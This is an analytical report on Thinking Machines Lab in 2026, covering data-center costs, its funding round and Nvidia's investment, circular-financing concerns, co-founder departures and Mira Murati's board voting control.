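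With 72 GPUs in each rack, the data center would have about 256,000. If 5,000 chips could complete Inkling's initial training in 26 days, 256,000 chips of the same speed could in theory do it in about 12 hours. Vera Rubin chips are faster than the ones available when the company trained Inkling, so a gigawatt would let Thinking Machines try to train much larger models.

Other estimates are in the same range. LexisNexis' *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal* cites industry executives who put the figure at around $50 billion. Mujtaba also gives a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $8 million per rack, which would reduce Liu's total by roughly $4 billion. In late 2025 the research firm Bernstein estimated only $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), but for an older generation of racks. Nvidia's own figure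 at the time was $50 billion to $60 billion.

The construction cost is a little misleading for a company that may never own the building. The research organization Epoch AI estimates the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center by spreading the price of the chips and buildings over their useful lives and adding running costs such as electricity and staff. Its estimate for Nvidia's older GB200 systems is about $8.5 billion a year, rising to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Liu's figures for Vera Rubin give a similar total of $9.1 billion a year, with $1.3 billion for electricity and $7.8 billion for the hardware's declining value.

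The table compares the possible size of the funding round with both kinds of cost.

| Amount raised | Share of Liu's $47 billion | Time it would pay for a gigawatt at $8.5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.1% | About 6 weeks |
| $5 billion | 10.6% | About 7 months |
| $5.5 billion | 11.7% | About 8 months |
| $6 billion | 12.8% | About 8½ months |

So even the larger round would pay for only a small part of the plan.

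### Why the company doesn't need $47 billion now

Thinking Machines would use the new money to train models, rent computing infrastructure and hire people, according to PYMNTS, citing The Information. Hiring is probably the smallest of these expenses. Axios put the staff at roughly 120 in March, and if each employee cost $1 million a year, the total would be about 2% of $5.5 billion. Training is also largely a computing cost, so most of the money would probably go to whoever supplies the chips.

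If Thinking Machines rents, somebody else buys the chips and the building, and Thinking Machines pays to use them over several years. It already rents at least some of its computing from Google Cloud, which has supplied it since 2025 and announced a larger contract in April 2026 for racks of GB300 chips, the generation just before Vera Rubin (Google Cloud, 2026). In early tests, Thinking Machines trained and ran models twice as fast on GB300s as on the generation before them. TechCrunch's source valued the contract in the "single-digit billions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that this would pay for the equivalent of 50 to 200 megawatts, or 5% to 20% of a gigawatt.

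In September 2026 the data center company Crusoe announced a much smaller contract with Thinking Machines, worth $65 million a year. At Epoch AI's rate, that would pay for less than 8 megawatts. Crusoe will run Inkling and two versions of the Chinese model GLM on machines reserved for Thinking Machines, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026). The chips are mainly for running models and will mostly be in Crusoe's small one-megawatt data centers, as 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026) reports. FutureSearch also lists a May order for 5,000 Nvidia chips, worth $471.7 million, but cites only a Substack newsletter.

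Renting chips is not cheap, because their owner has to make a profit. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to pay $35 billion for computing at a data center of roughly 350 megawatts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026). At the same price per megawatt, a gigawatt would cost about $100 billion over an equally long contract.

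The owner can borrow much of what the chips cost. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lambda, which rents out computing, raised about $1 billion of debt to buy Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease. Microsoft is very likely to pay its rent, so the lenders are taking little risk on the customer. They would take more risk on a startup with annualized revenue in the hundreds of millions, and might want a stronger company to guarantee its payments. Nvidia could do this, but there is no sign so far that it has.

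Thinking Machines can also add computing capacity in stages. At Epoch AI's rate, $5.5 billion would pay for 200 megawatts for a little over three years, if the company spent it on nothing else. By then it would need either much more revenue or another funding round. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Thinking Machines will have about 740 megawatts from all its suppliers by the end of 2028, with a one-in-ten chance of 180 megawatts or less. The forecast probably predates the September talks, since it counts only the seed round and Nvidia's March investment as funding. A new round would make the higher outcomes more likely.

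FutureSearch found no publicly identified site, host or power contract for the Vera Rubin systems. That would be a bad sign if Thinking Machines had to build its own data center by early 2027, but it is less worrying if the company rents. By November Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin racks to five cloud companies, including Google Cloud, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Thinking Machines could therefore start with a modest number of racks in an existing supplier's buildings and still meet its target date.

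### Where Nvidia's money would go

Some of the $2.5 billion to $3 billion that Nvidia may invest would probably return to it. The amount depends on contracts that the companies haven't published.

1. Nvidia pays $2.5 billion for 5.6% of Thinking Machines, and other investors put in another $2.5 billion.
2. Thinking Machines spends $4 billion of the total on renting computing and the rest on salaries and other costs.
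3. The cloud companies use the $4 billion to pay for chips, buildings, electricity and loans, and keep some as profit. If half of it goes toward Nvidia's products, Nvidia gets $2 billion in sales.
4. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after paying to make its products, so it earns roughly $1.5 billion from those sales, before research costs and taxes.

The figure of one half is a guess. Racks make up 69% of Liu's construction cost, but part of their price goes to suppliers other than Nvidia, and rent also has to cover electricity and the cloud companies' profit. The steps can also happen in a different order. A cloud company often buys the chips first, so Nvidia may record the sale long before Thinking Machines pays any rent.

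Nvidia's $2.5 billion investment probably adds little to its sales, so Nvidia is mostly just buying shares in a startup. The $1.5 billion it earned on the chips would reduce the effective price of those shares to $1 billion only if nobody else had wanted the chips. Nvidia's sales have doubled in a year, so other customers would probably have bought most of them. Thinking Machines might also have rented Nvidia's chips with somebody else's money, as it did before March.

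### How the investment appears in Nvidia's accounts

When Nvidia buys shares in a company, it records them as an asset, not revenue. It records revenue only when it sells something, such as a rack of chips to a cloud company. Later gains or losses on the shares go under "other income and expense", as in Nvidia's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary*. If Thinking Machines' share price tripled, Nvidia's profit could rise but its revenue would stay the same.

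These gains can be large. In accounts published in August 2026, Nvidia reported net income of $58.3 billion under standard US accounting rules for the quarter that ended in April. Its adjusted figure, which leaves out some items, was $45.5 billion. Investment gains probably explain most of the gap, because net income was higher than the $53.5 billion Nvidia earned from operations before tax.

The new round could produce a gain of this kind, because Nvidia already owns shares from the seed round, and a sale of new shares at a $40 billion valuation would probably let it record them at about 3.3 times what it paid. Nvidia would then have supplied half the money in the deal that raised the value of its own shares. But Accel would lead the round, and it has less reason than Nvidia to accept too high a price because it doesn't sell chips.

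The $2.5 billion to $3 billion is small for Nvidia. It equals 2.2% to 2.6% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for its latest quarter, or about two days' sales. Even if all of it came back as chip purchases within three months, it would barely change Nvidia's results.

Across all its investments, though, Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That equals about a fifth of its $293.6 billion in revenue over the same three quarters. Much of the money will never return to Nvidia, and some of the rest will take years to do so, so the share of its sales that Nvidia has paid for itself must be well below a fifth. But Nvidia also supports customers in other ways. It has more than $170 billion "on the line" for neoclouds,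 companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, according to *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’ as Nvidia’s bet tops $170bn* (Dina, 2026), which cites The Information.

### The criticism of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that buys the supplier's products. Critics worry that this makes demand look stronger than it is. Chip orders normally show that somebody expects to use the chips profitably, but an order Nvidia has helped pay for is weaker evidence of this. If shareholders treat the two kinds of order alike, they may value Nvidia too highly, which makes it easier for Nvidia to fund more customers. The Next Web makes a version of this argument about Thinking Machines under the heading "Nvidia is buying its own demand".

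The other worry is that losses would spread. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov calls Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown, because it would lose sales while its investments also lost value. If Thinking Machines failed, Nvidia would lose both its stake and a customer. The cloud companies would lose its rental payments and have to find new customers for the chips, probably at lower prices if other AI startups were failing too. They would then buy fewer new chips, and those with large debts might also fail. Something similar happened to the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel, which lent customers money to buy their products in the late 1990s and lost heavily when many of those customers went bankrupt.

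Nvidia has several reasons for investing that don't depend on inflating its sales. On an earnings call in November 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang defended the investments by saying it was important that all the leading models run on Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune (2025). A summary of the call by Alpha Spread, a financial data company, adds that Nvidia wanted closer technical ties with AI developers, wider use of CUDA (its software for programming its chips) and good financial returns. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Huang has since resigned, so these may not remain the company's priorities.

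Nvidia has particular reasons to invest in Thinking Machines. Google and AMD sell competing AI chips, and developers may prefer Nvidia's if new models run best on them. Because Thinking Machines gives its models away, making them run well on Nvidia's hardware could influence which chips thousands of other businesses buy. The Next Web reports that Nvidia presents its involvement as support for American open-source AI. Open-source AI also benefits Nvidia, which sells more chips if many companies run their own models than if a few big labs, some with their own chips, run them for everyone.

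Supplier finance is also common. Carmakers lend people money to buy cars, and few people would call the demand for cars fake, because the buyers want the cars and mostly repay the loans from their wages. Selling shares is safer for Thinking Machines than borrowing, because it would never have to pay Nvidia back, whereas Lucent's and Nortel's customers had debts they couldn't repay. Nvidia could lose no more on the new shares than it paid for them.

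The defense works only if money eventually comes in from outside the circle. Drivers can pay from their wages, but a lab whose investors pay for its chips has to find customers before those investors lose patience.

### What would show that the demand is real

Thinking Machines has paying customers, including large ones like Bridgewater. At Epoch AI's rate, annualized revenue of $300 million would pay for about 35 megawatts if the company had no other costs. Current sales could cover at most 3.5% of the planned gigawatt, and investors would have to pay for the rest until sales caught up. That is normal for a young lab, but most of the planned chip use still depends on customers the company may or may not win.

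The most useful evidence would be audited revenue that grew at least as fast as spending on computing. It would also help to know who the customers were, because Bridgewater pays with money it earns from investing, whereas Mercor depends on AI labs and would suffer in the same slowdown as Nvidia. If the contracts make Nvidia's investment depend on Thinking Machines using Nvidia chips, or let Nvidia pay in installments as the racks are installed, the deal is closer to a discount on hardware than to an ordinary investment. It would be reassuring if Accel and others paid the same price for the other half of the round, and if a cloud company rented Thinking Machines hundreds of megawatts without a guarantee from Nvidia.

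In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence. The lab said the money would let it increase its computing tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. The lab has no product or customers, so it can pay for the chips it needs only with investors' money.

Anthropic's $35 billion contract is circular too, because Nvidia has invested in Lambda, which will fill the data center with Nvidia's chips. But Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so about six months of revenue at that rate would equal the contract. Thinking Machines is much closer to Safe Superintelligence. It has customers, but its contract with Google Cloud may already cost more each year than those customers pay.

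## Who has left, who remains and who has control

Thinking Machines' seed investors were paying largely for the people Murati had hired. Only two of the company's six co-founders, Murati and John Schulman, are still there.

| Co-founder | Left | Went to | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | Reportedly leaving Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | January 14, 2026 | OpenAI | Joined Google, August 2026 |
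| Luke Metz | January 14, 2026 | OpenAI | – |
| Lilian Weng | Late July 2026 | OpenAI | – |
| John Schulman | Still there, as chief scientist | – | – |
| Mira Murati | Still there, as chief executive | – | – |

### How the four co-founders left

Tulloch moved to Meta in October 2025, according to eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* (2026). He left within a year, and a person briefed on the matter said he had stayed only until Meta launched its new Muse models, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). Tulloch's reason for leaving and next job are unclear.

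A New York Times account, republished in Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, describes a January 12 meeting between Murati and three colleagues who had become deeply unhappy with the company's direction: Zoph, then chief technology officer; Metz; and the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Zoph had been talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, since October about going back. On January 14, Murati told a staff meeting that she had fired Zoph. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz posted on the company's Slack that they were quitting, The Information reported. OpenAI hired all three.

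Thinking Machines and OpenAI disagree about why Zoph left. Murati told staff the reason was "unethical conduct", according to a report cited in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). The Information's source cited poor performance and speaking with competitors. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns. Neither company has published evidence for its version. In both versions, Zoph was talking to a competitor while he was chief technology officer and Thinking Machines was trying to raise money.

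Zoph stayed at OpenAI for about seven months, then moved to Google. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson welcoming Zoph back to work on Gemini models as a vice president of research. Zoph also announced the move on X, according to 新浪网's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026).

Weng announced her departure in the last week of July, saying being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Within days, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

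### The rest of the founding team

By May 2026, 13 of the 42 people on the founding team had left, according to Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026), which drew on LinkedIn profiles and four sources. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI. The 42 include the co-founders. Murati announced only about 30 researchers in February 2025, so the 42 probably also include people who joined soon afterward or weren't researchers.

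Weng was still at the company in May, so her exit brought the number to at least 14, or exactly a third. In November Стаценко wrote that a third of "the team" had left, which is wrong if it means a third of all employees. The company grew from roughly 100 employees in January to about 120 in March and over 150 in May, so it was hiring faster than it was losing people.

### Why they left

Money was a big part of why people left. One person who left told Business Insider that some offers to founding members were worth hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years. Many of them had also just passed their "one-year cliff". Startups usually hand over an employee's shares gradually, often over four years, but none until the end of the first year.

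Suppose the early employee with 1 million shares was on a four-year vesting schedule and left after exactly one year. At the seed price of $100 a share, the employee would keep 250,000 shares worth $25 million and give up 750,000 worth $75 million. An offer of more than $100 million would easily cover that loss. At the $333 a share implied by a $40 billion valuation, the forfeited shares would be worth $250 million, so closing the round would make the company's people much more expensive to poach. But Kahn and Goldman point out that researchers may see shares in a young lab as riskier than shares in Google or Meta, which they can sell on a stock exchange.

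Kahn and Goldman also suggest that researchers may have wanted more computing power than a young lab could get. WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* quotes a source who described a long disagreement between Murati and others at the company over "the product, the technology, and the future". According to the New York Times, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had urged Murati to strike a deal with another company. Meta had discussed buying Thinking Machines, and Murati had grown closer to Anthropic's chief executive, but neither led to a deal. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money mattered most and that the frustration over products had recently eased.

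Murati herself put the turnover down to the compressed pace of building a frontier AI lab, according to LatestLY's *Mira Murati Back on Spotlight*.

Other labs have this problem too. In July Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, even though it has plenty of cash and chips. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) argues that many AI founders are researchers at heart and less attached to a particular company than earlier founders were. If that is right, $5 billion would help Thinking Machines keep people but wouldn't guarantee it. In October 2025 Axios suggested that venture firms add stricter terms for retaining founders to their deals, but ten months later it found that they had not.

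### Who stayed and who arrived

Schulman, who worked on the LoRA research behind Tinker, is the most important of those who stayed. Soumith Chintala left Meta for Thinking Machines and replaced Zoph as chief technology officer. Chintala co-created PyTorch, the free software that many AI researchers use to build and train models. The company also hired Kenny Yu from TBD Lab, the elite Meta group that Tulloch had joined. Carina Hong, who runs the startup Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines tries to poach more of her researchers than any other company. In March, Thinking Machines advertised for someone to redesign how it gives shares to employees.

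All four Inkling models came out after the January departures. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported the first release on July 15, six months after Zoph and Metz left. This is good evidence that the company can train a large model without them. Zoph specializes in reinforcement learning and the other training that follows a model's initial training, and reinforcement learning made up most of Inkling's later training.

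Inkling is weaker evidence about Weng, because she left about two weeks after its release. The November models are a better test because they came out more than three months after she left, and Inkling 2 Small was a big improvement. However, some of the work on them may have started while she was still there.

### Whether the departures sank the earlier round

The Next Web counts the departures among the reasons the company failed to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion or more. The order of events makes this plausible but also suggests the round was already in trouble.

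| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Tulloch leaves for Meta, and Zoph begins talking to Altman |
| Mid-November 2025 | Bloomberg reports early talks at about $50 billion |
| By January 12, 2026 | The company is already struggling to raise money at that price |
| January 14, 2026 | Murati fires Zoph, and Metz and Schoenholz quit |
| March 10, 2026 | Nvidia and Thinking Machines announce an investment of undisclosed size |
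| July 15, 2026 | The company releases Inkling |
| Late July 2026 | Weng leaves |
| September 3, 2026 | The Information reports talks at $40 billion or more |

The New York Times reported that the company was having trouble raising money, among other problems, before Murati fired Zoph. So the January departures can't have caused the original difficulty, but it may have helped cause them, because people who doubt that their company can raise money at a high valuation have more reason to take a rival's offer.

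The departures could still have caused the round to fail. Venture investors dislike founders leaving, and these founders left during the talks. The former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to damage the company's fundraising, though that is one unnamed person's speculation. Investors could also object to the price. In January The Information wrote that the company had "yet to prove why it deserves an expensive valuation".

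Later events also suggest that departures alone don't stop investors. Nvidia invested two months after the January exits, although it also had an interest in selling chips. In September, about five weeks after Weng left, Accel was in talks to lead a round at four-fifths of the valuation sought in 2025. By then the company had its own models and far more revenue. None of the investors who turned the company down has publicly explained why. The departures probably made a difficult round harder to close, but there is no good evidence that it would have closed without them.

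### How Murati's vote works

With most of the other co-founders gone, the company depends even more on Murati, and she has unusual power over it. A company's board of directors normally hires and fires the chief executive and decides whether to accept an offer for the company. Each director usually has one vote. In 2025 The Information reported, from documents shown to potential investors, that the terms of the seed round gave Murati as many votes as all the other directors together, plus one:

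Murati's votes = other directors' votes + 1

If the board has Murati and four other directors, the others have one vote each and Murati has five, so she wins 5 to 4 even if they all oppose her. If Accel and Nvidia each add a director, Murati has seven votes and still wins 7 to 6. New investors can't outvote her, however many directors they add.

The Information described this as essentially a full veto over decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and setting their pay. The formula gives Murati more than a veto, because she can also approve something that every other director opposes. Lawyers told The Information that this much control was unprecedented, although Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures had just seen a similar arrangement at a defense AI startup.

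Shareholders normally elect the directors, but the founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the usual number of votes, according to Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*. This would make it hard for investors to get around the board by voting. After a $5 billion raise, the company in the earlier example would have 135 million shares. If the founding team held 10 million of them, those shares would have 1 billion votes and the others would have 125 million. The team would control 89% of the votes while owning 7.4% of the company, and even 1% of the shares would give it a majority.

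It isn't clear how many of these shares Murati holds, or whether the people who have left still have their extra votes. Companies often convert such shares to ordinary ones when the holder leaves. If Thinking Machines doesn't, some of the votes belong to people who now work for its competitors.

### What new investors could influence

Accel and Nvidia have the most influence before they sign, when they can bargain over the voting terms as well as the price, or refuse to invest. They could also negotiate a shareholder right to approve certain company actions, such as issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Investors commonly get such rights, and the board could not override them. A board seat would still give an investor information and a chance to persuade Murati.

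After signing, investors couldn't use the board to replace Murati, sell the company or stop it from giving away its models. They would mostly have to wait for leverage until the company needed more money, which might be soon given how much computing it plans to use. Nvidia would have some extra influence because it supplies the chips.

Don Butler of the venture firm Thomvest Ventures gave Garfinkle an argument for accepting these terms. If the company failed, a big technology company would probably still pay $1 billion or $2 billion for the team, and the liquidation preference would return the investors' money. In the meantime, they would own a stake in a company that might become the next Google. The argument was reasonable for a $2 billion round but is much weaker for a $5 billion one. To return the new investors' money, a buyer would have to pay at least $5 billion, or $7 billion if they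 and the seed investors ranked equally, for a team that has lost most of its co-founders. Murati would also have to agree to sell.

### For and against founder control

Founder control can protect a long-term aim. Murati has enough votes to keep publishing the models' weights even if investors object. An investor-controlled board might have accepted an early offer from Meta. Sands told Garfinkle that investors tend to gain board seats over successive funding rounds until they can outvote the founders, and that Murati's arrangement prevents this. Her directors couldn't remove her the way OpenAI's directors removed Altman in 2023.

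The company is also a public benefit corporation, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. That gives Murati some legal protection if she puts the mission ahead of returns, but the voting formula doesn't require her to. She could just as easily use her votes to close the models and pursue profit.

The main argument against the arrangement is that nobody on the board can correct a serious mistake. Nnamdi Okike of the venture firm 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that it "invalidates the core function of the board". The company has already divided once over Murati's judgment, when three senior colleagues wanted a deal and she didn't make one. She may well have been right, since the company is now discussing a $40 billion valuation, but the investors could have done little if she had been wrong.

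Dina (2026) reported in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* that Murati used her first major public appearance in 18 months to argue that the AI industry has too few structural checks. According to LatestLY, she said people paid too much attention to the qualities of individual leaders and that well-intentioned organizations can drift without enough oversight. She was talking mainly about power in a few big organizations, but her argument applies just as well to a company whose chief executive can outvote the whole board.

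The 2026 round could change Murati's voting control. Garfinkle wrote that investors tend to bring back more traditional terms in later rounds if a company performs only moderately well, and Thinking Machines has less bargaining power after one failed attempt to raise money. But its revenue is growing, and Accel already accepted Murati's control when it joined the seed round. In September The Next Web still described her as having voting control over major decisions. No report of the 2026 talks gives new voting terms, so it is unknown whether Accel or Nvidia has asked for a change, or what would happen to Murati's extra votes if she left.
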